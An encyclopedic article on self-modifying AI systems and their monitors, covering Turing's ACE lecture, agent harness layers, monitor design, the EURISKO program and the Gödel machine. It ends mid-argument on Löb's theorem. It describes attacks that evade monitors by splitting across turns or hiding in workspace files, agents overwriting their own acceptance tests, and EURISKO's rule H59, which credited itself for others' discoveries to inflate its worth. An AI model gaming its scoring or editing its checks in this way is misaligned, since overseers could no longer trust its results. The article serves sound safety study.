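# Self-modifying AI systems and the programs that monitor them

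## What self-modification and automated monitoring mean

In computing, self-modification means that a system changes the code or other rules that determine its own later behaviour. Automated monitoring means that one program observes another and reports, blocks or stops what it does. These ideas underlie the predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will come to change their own code and that people will use programs to supervise other programs. The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed one of these ideas at some length and mentioned the other in passing in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he was then designing.

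Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, reprints the text. Turing was answering the familiar complaint that a computer can only do what it has been instructed to do. He asked his audience to imagine a machine whose initial "instruction tables", his term for programs, could occasionally modify themselves. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still be doing useful calculations, possibly the ones its builders had wanted but more efficiently. Turing wanted a machine that learns from experience, and he said that "letting the machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism for this", but added that "this of course does not get us very far." He did not explain this reservation. He most likely meant that letting a machine alter its instructions does not determine which alterations it should make, or how to tell a good one from a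 bad one.

### Instructions in the same memory as data

Turing could talk of altering instructions because of where the ACE was to keep them. The first large electronic computers, the British Colossus and the American ENIAC, held no program in memory. To give them a fresh task, as Copeland and Proudfoot recount in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, operators had to re-route cables and set switches by hand. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as the numbers it works on, and in the same form. An instruction is then itself a number, and the machine can do arithmetic on it. Suppose a program has to add up a long list of numbers that begins in memory cell 100:

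1. Add the number in cell 100 to the total.
2. Add 1 to the cell number in line 1.
3. Go back to line 1.

On the first pass, the machine adds the contents of cell 100 to the total and then overwrites line 1 with "Add the number in cell 101 to the total". On the next pass, it adds cell 101 and overwrites the line again. Three lines can replace thousands of lines this way, but a minute later the program in memory differs from the one somebody loaded.

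This program never stops, but Turing's lecture describes a way to end a loop using the same technique. His example finds the reciprocal of a number *a* by repeated correction. The machine replaces each guess *u* with the better guess *u* + *u*(1 − *au*), and the guesses converge on 1/*a* if |1 − *au*| is less than 1 for the first guess. The machine also computes a quantity that equals 1 when |1 − *au*| has fallen below 2⁻³¹ and 0 otherwise, and adds it to the instruction at the fork. The instruction stays the same until the quantity is 1, when it becomes a different instruction that takes the machine out of the loop. Turing called this "constructing an instruction and then obeying it".

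Engineers at Manchester got a stored-program machine running in 1948 and immediately saw the benefit of a program that could alter itself, according to the University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* (1997). The same page describes such programs as rare today. Programmers mostly stopped writing them once hardware could step through a list without changing the instructions. But nearly all computers since EDSAC, the Cambridge machine of 1949, have kept program and data in the same memory, according to the *EDSAC Blue Plaque Event Commemorative Booklet* (2026); the exceptions are Harvard machines, which are still common in signal processing. Almost any computer can therefore run a program that rewrites itself, though for most of the history of computing hardly anyone had a good reason to write one.

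In his essay on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) asked how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe how it will react to anything that happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules while others stay fixed, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In the adding program, line 1 changes, but the circuits that carry out "add" and "go back" do not. Every self-modifying system has a part like this that it cannot change. A claim that a program "rewrites itself" is incomplete without an account of which parts are fixed.

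### Four layers of an AI system's own code

That boundary is harder to find in an AI system of 2026, because "its own code" can refer to quite different things. Most of the systems at issue are agents built around a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness". The harness is an ordinary program, here called the agent code, that assembles prompts, processes the model's answers, calls external tools and repeats these steps until the task is done. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" more widely, to include the agent's memory and written instructions. When discussing self-modification, it is better to distinguish four layers, which are prompts and memory, agent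 code, the model's weights, and the pipeline outside the agent that trains the next model.

Prompts and memory are text that the model reads before it acts. An agent that writes down "the tests in this project only pass after a restart" and reads the note a week later has changed its own behaviour without editing any code. ReasoningBank, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues survey, does this systematically by extracting general strategies from past attempts that the model itself has judged to be successes or failures. Other agents store "skills", written procedures that may include scripts, which blurs the line between memory and code.

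An agent's code is software, and language models can write software, so an agent with access to the files it runs from can edit them. Two research systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, do this.

Weights are the numbers in a neural network that store what it learned in training. A training program adjusts them a little at a time in response to examples. People don't write weights by hand and can't usefully correct them line by line, as they can with code. A model that "edits its own weights" therefore supplies or selects the training material, or the settings for the update, and another program does the arithmetic.

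The pipeline is the data, code and experiments a laboratory uses to make its next model. An AI system that improves the pipeline changes its successor rather than itself. Turing described a version of this in 1947 too. He divided the people who would work with the ACE into servants, who would feed it cards, and masters, who would write its instruction tables. He expected the machine to take over both roles, because any technique that had become routine could be turned into an instruction table. He also thought the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

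Ordinary learning already changes two of these layers, the weights and the memory. Training consists of changing the weights. It happens mostly before release, under a program that people wrote and started, and the weights then typically stay fixed once a model is in use, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. After release, an agent with a memory changes that memory as it works. If either change counts as self-modification, the prediction about self-changing AI came true long ago, and on a broad enough definition Turing's reciprocal loop fulfilled it in 1947. Some people use the term only for a deployed model that retrains itself unsupervised, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises builders of production systems to treat as out of scope. Much of the disagreement over whether AI "modifies itself" seems to come from people with different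 layers in mind.

A system can also modify itself without improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) repeats a three-level scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is bare self-modification, as in a polymorphic computer virus, which alters its own code without getting better at anything. The next two levels are forms of recursive self-improvement, a process in which each improved version helps to produce the next. In the weak form, a system improves its performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. In the strong form, the system improves its ability to improve. The paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached this top level.

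*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues against relying on a ranking of the layers by danger that puts notes and scripts at the harmless end and weights at the other. Frozen weights plausibly limit how good a system can get, but they don't guarantee that the range of programs it can build around itself is fixed, because an agent with frozen weights can still write new tools and then use them.

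### What a monitor is

Turing's passing remark in the lecture was that programmers should have the ACE keep testing identities that ought to hold if there were no errors. For instance, after computing a reciprocal, it could multiply the result by the original number and check that the answer was 1. When a check failed, the machine was to stop and display a 32-bit word on neon bulbs to show the staff which check it was. These checks were part of the program they tested, so they are at most a precursor of the monitor, which is a separate program. But whoever wrote them had to make the same decisions as someone building a monitor for an AI agent today.

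One difference between monitors is what they read. A monitor may read the agent's actions, meaning the commands it runs, the files it touches and the messages it sends. It may also read the chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons before it acts or answers, or take measurements inside the neural network. Actions do the damage, but a command to delete a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or destroying evidence. The chain of thought may reveal the purpose, if it reflects the agent's reasoning accurately. Attacks can be hidden in anything the monitor does not read. Chen and colleagues mention test attacks that an attacker splits across several turns of a conversation, and others that sit in a file in the agent's workspace, which a monitor that reads only the conversation would miss.

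Timing matters as much. A monitor that checks actions beforehand delays every one of them, including the harmless ones. Reviewing the records afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but it prevents nothing. That may be good enough where somebody can undo the harm, but not for a payment or a leaked password. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) similarly notes that rolling a system back reverses only the effects that the recovery scheme covers. It recommends prior authorization, together with physical or spending limits, for actions with serious consequences.

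Monitors also differ in whether they can block an action or only report it. Which is better depends heavily on the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. If an agent performs 10,000 harmless actions a day and its monitor has a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor will raise 100 false alarms daily. If the monitor only reports, somebody has 100 extra items to read. If it blocks, it interrupts legitimate work 100 times, and the people who depend on the agent will soon want the threshold for flagging raised, which makes the monitor miss more of the real cases.

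In a self-modifying system there is one more place for a check, between the proposal of a change and its adoption. Zhou and colleagues write one round of self-improvement as a chain of three functions. With *A* for the current system, *P* proposes a candidate version, *F* gathers feedback on it, and *R* decides what to keep:

*A*(next) = *R*( *A*, *F*( *P*(*A*) ) )

The rule inside *R* is the acceptance test, the check that a proposed change must pass before the system adopts it. Turing's mechanism lacked such a way to tell good changes from bad. In practice, the tests are narrow. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) observes that recent methods rewrite different things but mostly accept a rewrite if the model judges it useful or a single overall score rises. A change can pass both tests and still be unsafe. Chen and colleagues argue that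 an update's local success is evidence that it is useful but does not authorize its wider use.

### Why a check on one version does not carry over to the next

Turing planned for the ACE to pause once its instruction tables were in memory so that staff could check that they were correct. That check remains valid for the whole run unless the program alters its own tables, in which case it covers only the start. A company has the same problem if it tests an agent before release and then lets it keep revising itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety needs to be checked at every change and again whenever the agent reuses what it has changed.

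The benchmark *SEABench* (2026) provides early measurements of how much difference this makes. It compared agents that had revised themselves from experience, without changing their weights, against copies that had not. The revised agents completed 47.2% of 720 tasks, against 35.7% for the unrevised copies, but they also produced 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (about 32%), against 833 in the same number (about 24%). The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure, so neither failure rate should be expected in everyday use, though the rate was high even for the unrevised agents. The gap matters for monitoring because someone who had tested only the unrevised agents would have underestimated the revised agents' failure rate by about eight percentage points.

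Other experiments also found that agents became less safe as they changed themselves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured, every 20 steps, how often attacks succeeded against agents that stored and reused their experience in a household environment. The rate rose sharply early on and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that every model it tested became less safe after its weights were trained on data it had generated itself. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, whose rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. These are research systems under test conditions, and most were not built to preserve safety as they changed. The survey treats it as an open question whether a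 loop with no human in it can preserve a safety property from one version to the next.

Reading the new version line by line is seldom enough to predict what it will do. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it and could predict its behavior only to some extent. That is still a fair description of how well people understand a model's weights.

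A worse difficulty is that a self-modifying program can overwrite its own checks. Suppose the adding program has a fourth line, which the machine reaches on every pass: "If the total exceeds 1,000, stop." That line sits in a memory cell, and a program that can write to any cell can overwrite it by accident, simply by using the wrong address. Likewise, an agent that can edit every file on its computer can edit the file that holds its acceptance test or its monitor's rules, and a process that keeps whatever scores best may end up keeping a version whose test has become easier to pass. The obvious remedy is to put the check in the fixed part, where the system cannot change it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* calls for independent controls of this kind, and for a rule that creating a new capability does not give an agent the authority to use it. By 1972, security engineers had worked out what requirements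 a check must meet to deserve trust, though there are mathematical limits on what any program can establish about another.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that unbounded self-improvement would require the system's evaluation to develop along with the system. If that is right, a check that never changes will eventually either limit the system or become outdated, while a check that does change needs something else to verify it. The details of each case therefore matter more than the label "self-improving" or "monitored".

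Four questions cover the details of a self-modifying system: what it can change, what stays fixed, who or what approves a change, and what happened when it ran. The adding program can change one number in one instruction. The rest of the program and the machine's circuits stay fixed, and nothing approves the changes. When it runs, it adds up the list and then continues past the end.

A monitor can be described by what it observes, when it acts, what it can stop, and who checks it. Turing's checks on the ACE would have covered only the quantities that a programmer had thought to compare. They would have acted during the calculation and could have stopped the whole machine. The only check on them would have been the staff's inspection of the memory before the program ran.

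## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

Turing did not settle how a machine that changes its own instructions should choose the changes. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s, was an early attempt to let a program choose them. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, and applied them to one another as well as to the subject under study.

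EURISKO's predecessor, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with 243 heuristics that Lenat supplied. AM represented each concept as a short piece of code, written in the programming language Lisp, that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The test for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was a set too. Replacing "set" with "list" in that code gives a test for another sensible concept, lists of lists. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), attributes AM's success to this closeness between Lisp and mathematics. Useful mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, so an edit made without understanding often produced another useful idea. But as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the edits stopped producing useful results, and AM could not find better heuristics for the new concepts. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear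 to Work* (1984), recall that it had seemed straightforward to fix this by adding heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore.

### Rules in small pieces

Getting EURISKO to rewrite its own rules successfully took about six years. At first each heuristic was two blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, and many of the blocks ran to more than a page. "Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat wrote of the attempts to edit them. He gradually split the blocks into dozens of smaller fields, or slots, each with a known job, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce usable rules fairly often.

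Everything in EURISKO, from a prime number to a heuristic, had a record of this kind, which Lenat called a unit. A heuristic's unit had one slot for a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant and another for a slower test of whether it really was. Other slots held the actions to take, such as printing a message, defining a new unit or proposing a task. Each unit also had a worth between 0 and 1000, which was supposed to reflect how useful it had been. When EURISKO spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons in a war game, with little result, the worth of the energy-gun unit fell from 500 to 400.

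The program chose its work from agendas, lists of tasks in order of priority. Lenat (1981) kept a log of a run on 20 March 1981. Its second task, a typical one, was to find examples of perfect squares, because nobody can study a concept without examples. The task had a priority of 825 and a note crediting heuristic H7. EURISKO took the top task, ran the relevant heuristics on it until they finished or time ran out, and recorded what had happened. Those heuristics could add further tasks to the agenda. At least one of them, H1, set a new task's priority to the average of H1's own worth and the worth of the unit to be worked on. Tasks proposed by a rule with a high worth could therefore run sooner.

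### One rule, altered and withdrawn

Lenat describes one such change, to a rule named H12. A heuristic for generalizing operations that had often succeeded added a task to the agenda to generalize H12, which had a long record of use. When EURISKO reached the task, another heuristic made a copy of H12, named H12′, and replaced the AND that joined the conditions in its quick relevance test with OR. The new rule needed only one of those conditions to hold instead of all of them.

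H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 did, but it passed the slower test no more often, and the quick test took about as long as before, so the change gained nothing. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, another generalizing the quick test at all, and a third changing the main connective in any slot. Since most heuristics written this way would be wrong or too broad, EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

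H12′ was already in use when EURISKO evaluated it. EURISKO did little testing of rules before adopting them; it mostly tried a rule and removed it later if its record was bad. An ordinary heuristic handled even the removal. In Lenat's log, rule H2, labeled "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", deletes a unit that has produced useless offspring once the unit's worth has fallen to 175.

Most edits in the log are less interesting than the one to H12. Rule H1 proposes specialized versions of anything that occasionally gives good results but usually gives bad ones. H1 itself met this condition, so EURISKO made five copies of it, each with a change in a different slot. One copy lost two words from its label. In another, a number that seems to control when a message appears changed from 13 to 9. When EURISKO next examined H1, the original and all five copies applied to it, and EURISKO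 reached the same conclusion six times.

EURISKO could also edit parts of its own program. Units described about half of its functions, as well as 200 common Lisp functions. Lisp has a test, EQUAL, for whether two structures have the same contents, and a faster one, EQ, for whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began exchanging one for the other in its own code. Most of the exchanges were useless or caused bugs, though a few were improvements. The program's main loop selects a task, carries it out and reviews the result. Lenat had stored this loop as units so that EURISKO could rewrite it, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs".

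### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known result came from the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The fleets' designs mostly decided the battles. Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and searched for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into design rules that guided the next alterations. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes to simulate, and the work had used 1,300 hours of computing by the time of the 1983 paper.

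The fleet that won in July 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Nearly all the other entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's, which favoured the larger fleet. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. EURISKO's fleet also included a tiny vessel that ordinary weapons could not hit. The program had discovered the value of such a ship by accident, when a lifeboat was the last survivor of a losing fleet and the winners could not destroy it. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and a new EURISKO fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won that year.

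Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Every morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. In his account, EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognized the importance of some of them and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar though less extreme fleet, which suggests that a person could get at least part of the way to the winning design without EURISKO.

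Many of the designs exploited flaws in the game. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win the tournament, and he doubted that much of it would apply to real ships.

### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

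EURISKO exploited a similar flaw in its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see why its worth was so high. After watching it closely, they found that whenever a conjecture with a high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat does not explain how H59 came to contain this code, but his log of March 1981 suggests how it could have got there by accident. The name of the rule to be credited was a word in the rule's own code, in a slot that EURISKO could edit. Four of the five copies of H1 proposed tasks under their own names. The fifth, H1-2, had an altered version of the slot that proposes tasks, and that version still named H1, so H1 apparently received the credit for H1-2's proposal. If an error instead made a rule credit itself for another rule's work, the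 rule's worth would rise, and a program that favours rules with high worth would tend to keep the error.

This is an early case of a self-modifying system corrupting its own measure of success. Lenat wanted worth to measure usefulness, but EURISKO could only calculate it from records of which rule had produced what, and the rules could write to those records. H59 raised its own worth without discovering anything. Because EURISKO favored rules with high worth, H59 could prosper without understanding the scoring system or aiming to deceive anyone. The damage could also spread, since a high worth could move a rule's proposals up the agenda and made the rule a natural candidate for generalization, which would have produced more rules like it.

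Preventing this kind of thing was particularly difficult because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard Lenat added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was probably the first deliberately protected part in a self-modifying AI program, and newer systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents also keep some parts fixed. Lenat does not list what the meta-level contained or report how well it worked.

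Protected code can stop a rule from forging its record, but a rule that forges nothing can still be bad. According to another heuristic in EURISKO, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It falsified nothing, and deleting rules was a normal part of the program's work. The heuristic was itself machine-made and was one of the first deleted, which Lenat called lucky.

The episode became a familiar story in AI safety. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg compare such rules to viruses. They say the rule named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, whereas Lenat says it claimed credit for conjectures. The evidence for H59 is a single paragraph in Lenat's paper, which is too little to rely on heavily for details, though the mechanism is quite plausible given how the program kept its records.

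### Doubts about its generality, and the recovered code

Lenat applied EURISKO to several subjects besides Traveller, with mixed results. In mathematics it started with about 200 concepts, considered another thousand in some 500 hours, and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. It did better in chip design, where *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports some novel designs and design rules from three experiments. But Gibbons, the team's circuit expert, decided early on that the program was working at too low a level of detail, and the team changed the description of the problem.

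This seems to me the main reservation about EURISKO as a general discoverer.

People chose EURISKO's subjects, typed in the starting concepts and decided how to represent them. Lenat himself attributes the apparent power of the Traveller search to a good choice of representation. He listed features that make a subject suitable, including that people have barely explored it and that a computer can simulate it. Traveller and chip design fitted the list best, but he admitted that this argument was circular because he had derived the list from his experience with those subjects.

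Other researchers disagreed about how well Lenat had explained his results. Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, agreed that AM's promise had not been fulfilled, but regarded EURISKO as an attempt, unusual in the field, to explain and repair an earlier program's problems. Outsiders could not run EURISKO to settle the matter because Lenat did not release the code and later said he had kept no copy.

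The code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes finding it in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford computer files, where Lenat's files had been behind a password while he was alive. The code is dense and has few comments, but another programmer, seveno4, got it running with almost no changes and published it in *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it on a modern computer.

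The recovered material confirms that EURISKO was a working program that rewrote its own heuristics. It also shows that the program needed help from Lenat, who interrupted the run during task 118 of the March 1981 log and added a missing case to one of the functions by hand. The tournament victories are harder to check. The log is older than the energy-gun unit, which Lenat created on 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament. *Eurisko lives*, a 2024 discussion among Traveller players, mentions only a promise to release the Traveller files later. No published study seems to have reproduced either the winning fleets or H59 from the recovered code.

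## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

EURISKO used each new rule before evaluating it, and the rule could alter the records used in the evaluation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) reverses this order. It describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides about rewrites, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will be beneficial. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas of arithmetic that refer to themselves.

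Schmidhuber had previously worked on self-changing programs that measured their rewards and from time to time undid any change that had not led to faster rewards. He thought the weakness of this method, and of Lenat's work, was that it measures how past changes turned out and does not necessarily favour the best changes.

### Solver, proof searcher and axioms

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, the solver, which might control a robot or look for a short route between cities. The solver can be bad at first. A second program, the proof searcher, runs at the same time and looks for rewrites worth making. Bas Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, adds a third part, a scheduler that divides the computer's time between the other two. He describes it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research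 Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The searcher can rewrite the solver, the scheduler and itself.

A proof needs axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. Schmidhuber's machine has six groups of them:

- Hardware axioms describe how the memory changes from one step to the next. One of his examples says, roughly, that the number pointing to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
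- Reward axioms give the value of certain inputs and the cost of actions and computation. In another example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of the input are both 1.
- Environment axioms contain whatever the builders know about the outside world, which may be no more than a class of probability distributions that includes the true one.
- Initial-state axioms describe the machine's own starting code.
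- A further group supplies ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.
- The utility axioms define the goal.

A Gödel machine can contain a complete description of itself by using the same technique that programmers have long used to write programs that print their own text.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. A typical one is the reward that the machine can expect for the rest of its life:

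*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *s* is the complete state of the machine's memory, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the last step the machine runs, and E is the expected value. The sum already accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, because that time can reduce the total reward.

The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. They can change a proof only through a few special instructions. One adds an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and a third adds an observation, for instance that memory cells 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555. Every line these instructions can add follows from the axioms or from what the machine has observed, so the machine never has to check a finished proof separately.

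### The target theorem

While it builds a proof, a proof technique can also write a candidate program, named *switchprog*, to replace the current one. The candidate takes over only if the proof ends in a line of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

*u*[ *s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁) ] > *u*[ *s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁) ]

The *switchbit* is one bit of memory. If it is 1, the candidate takes control, and if it is 0, the current program keeps running. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". In words, switching to the new program at time *t*₁ yields more expected utility than continuing with the old program, which would keep searching for other rewrites. The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because matching the proof against the machine's real state takes time. Only an instruction named *check* can set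 the bit. It makes sure that *t*₁ has not passed, sets the bit, waits, and hands over control.

Because the right-hand side includes what the machine could gain by searching further, the machine may reject a program that is better than its current one. Suppose it has 1,000 seconds left and its solver earns 2 points a second. It finds a program that takes 50 seconds to install, then earns 3 points a second and does no more searching. Switching would bring 950 × 3 = 2,850 points, against 2,000 for never changing. But suppose the axioms imply that another 100 seconds of search will turn up a program that earns 4 points a second and takes as long to install. Waiting would then bring 200 + 850 × 4 = 3,600 points, so the target theorem is false for the first program and the machine keeps searching.

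Once in control, the new program may overwrite the axioms, the proof searcher and even the target theorem. Only the hardware and a few parts it reserves, such as the clock, are fixed. Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) notes that the machine's rewrites can be optimal even when they destroy the proof searcher. That would make sense in a world where the best strategy is to press the same lever as fast as possible forever, since time spent on proofs would be wasted.

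### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal". If the axioms are consistent and can express the utility function, starting the new program now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later. This is because the target theorem compares switching now with continuing the search, and the utility of continuing already accounts for every program the search would later find. If one of those programs were worth waiting for, the machine could not have proved the theorem.

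The same reasoning covers how one rewrite affects later ones. A change to the proof searcher affects which changes the machine will make later, and those consequences are part of the expected utility on the left-hand side. Schmidhuber therefore doesn't need a second program to improve the improver, or a third to improve the second. He also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change does not lower expected utility.

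Under the theorem, a rewrite is "globally" optimal only relative to what this searcher would find from these axioms, so the result may be far worse than the best program that exists. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are true. If they omit the fact that memory chips sometimes fail, the machine can validly prove a false conclusion and rewrite itself because of it. Schmidhuber responds to doubts about using proof in an uncertain world by putting the uncertainty into the axioms. He extends this to the hardware, in which case each theorem holds only with some probability. This is a reasonable fix, but someone still has to get the probabilities right, and the machine cannot prove that they did.

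Gödel's own work implies another limit. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so there may be improvements whose value the machine can never prove. It has to ignore these, along with any it could prove only with more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber is untroubled by this, because if no proof exists "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt unproved improvements by trying them out. A programmer who replaces a slow routine runs some tests and watches for complaints, and would get little done if every change needed a proof. EURISKO's tournament fleets also came from trial battles.

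He has a better reply to the objection that the proofs would be hopelessly hard. The machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. Making one of the searcher's routines twice as fast is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install, whatever the exact utilities are. But the details matter more here than he allows, because a change to the searcher also affects which rewrites the machine will accept afterwards.

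### Why nobody has built a useful one

One reason is the time it takes to find the first proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives shorter proof techniques more time. A technique of *l* instructions, each drawn from *K* possible ones, gets a weight of *K*⁻ˡ. In phase *i*, the searcher runs every technique whose weight is at least 2⁻ⁱ for a number of steps equal to 2ⁱ times that weight, then starts again with twice the budget. He proves that this method has the best possible order of growth. If some technique can prove theorems of difficulty *k* in *f*(*k*) steps, the whole search needs at most a constant times *f*(*k*) steps.

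The constant can make the search too slow to be useful. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique that is 10 instructions long has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps, it first gets enough time in phase 50, by which point the search may have used about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 26 days at a billion steps a second. If the technique is 20 instructions long, the same calculation gives about 80 billion years. Schmidhuber criticized older universal methods for such constants. His machine is supposed to avoid this problem by proving that a faster searcher is worth installing, but the original slow searcher has to find that proof. His paper ends with the question of which useful theorems to add to the axioms at the start so that the searcher needn't discover them.

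Steunebrink and Schmidhuber discussed how to build a Gödel machine in a 2012 chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*. Steunebrink had by then built Sleight, a programming system in which a program can read and alter its own source code, variables and call stack (the record of which functions are waiting for which others to finish). Sleight divides the program's work into tiny blocks and allows interruptions between them. On an average desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million chances a second to stop and examine itself. Some earlier languages for self-modifying programs were based on the idea of an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Sleight imitates the tower with one interpreter and a stack of saved states. A process in Sleight can easily disable itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine that runs it, so in practice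 the design again has a fixed part.

In the MIRI interview, Steunebrink considered self-inspection at any time a solved technical problem. He was still working on how to describe the machine's rules of operation inside a program that the machine runs, which it needs before it can prove anything about its own behaviour. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they commonly rely on facts that do not change during reasoning, and here the facts include the prover's own changing memory. He named Löb's theorem as another possible hurdle. He was not too optimistic about starting such a program and waiting for results, and thought that people might have to raise an AI system, testing and correcting it along the way.

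This work does not seem to have produced a machine that proved a rewrite of itself would be useful and then made it. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, write that nobody had found a feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the best-known successor they cite, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the proof with performance tests, so Schmidhuber's theorem no longer applies.

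A faster theorem prover would help with the search for a proof, but someone would still have to supply the axioms. For a language-model agent, the axioms would have to define formally what counts as a good answer or a well-written program, and describe the users, the internet and a network with billions of weights precisely enough to reason about. Nobody knows how to write such axioms. Schmidhuber's scheme looks most natural for problems whose goals can be stated in a line of mathematics, such as finding the shortest tour of a graph or settling a mathematical conjecture quickly.

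### Löb's theorem and the trustworthy successor

The Gödel machine faces another difficulty, which neither speed nor better axioms would remove. Once it rewrites its proof searcher, the new program decides on every later rewrite, so the old program has to prove beforehand that the new one will decide well. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, examines this problem. An agent "tiles" if, by its own decision rule, it approves of building another agent much like itself, which approves of another in turn, like a repeating pattern on a floor. The entry *Tiling Agents* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, explains that in a purely logical setting, trusting later agents means being able to prove that their conclusions will be true.

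Löb's theorem stands in the way of that proof. Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Anyone who trusts T will accept □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. If T could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

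The argument for Löb's theorem uses Gödel's method of self-reference to write a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

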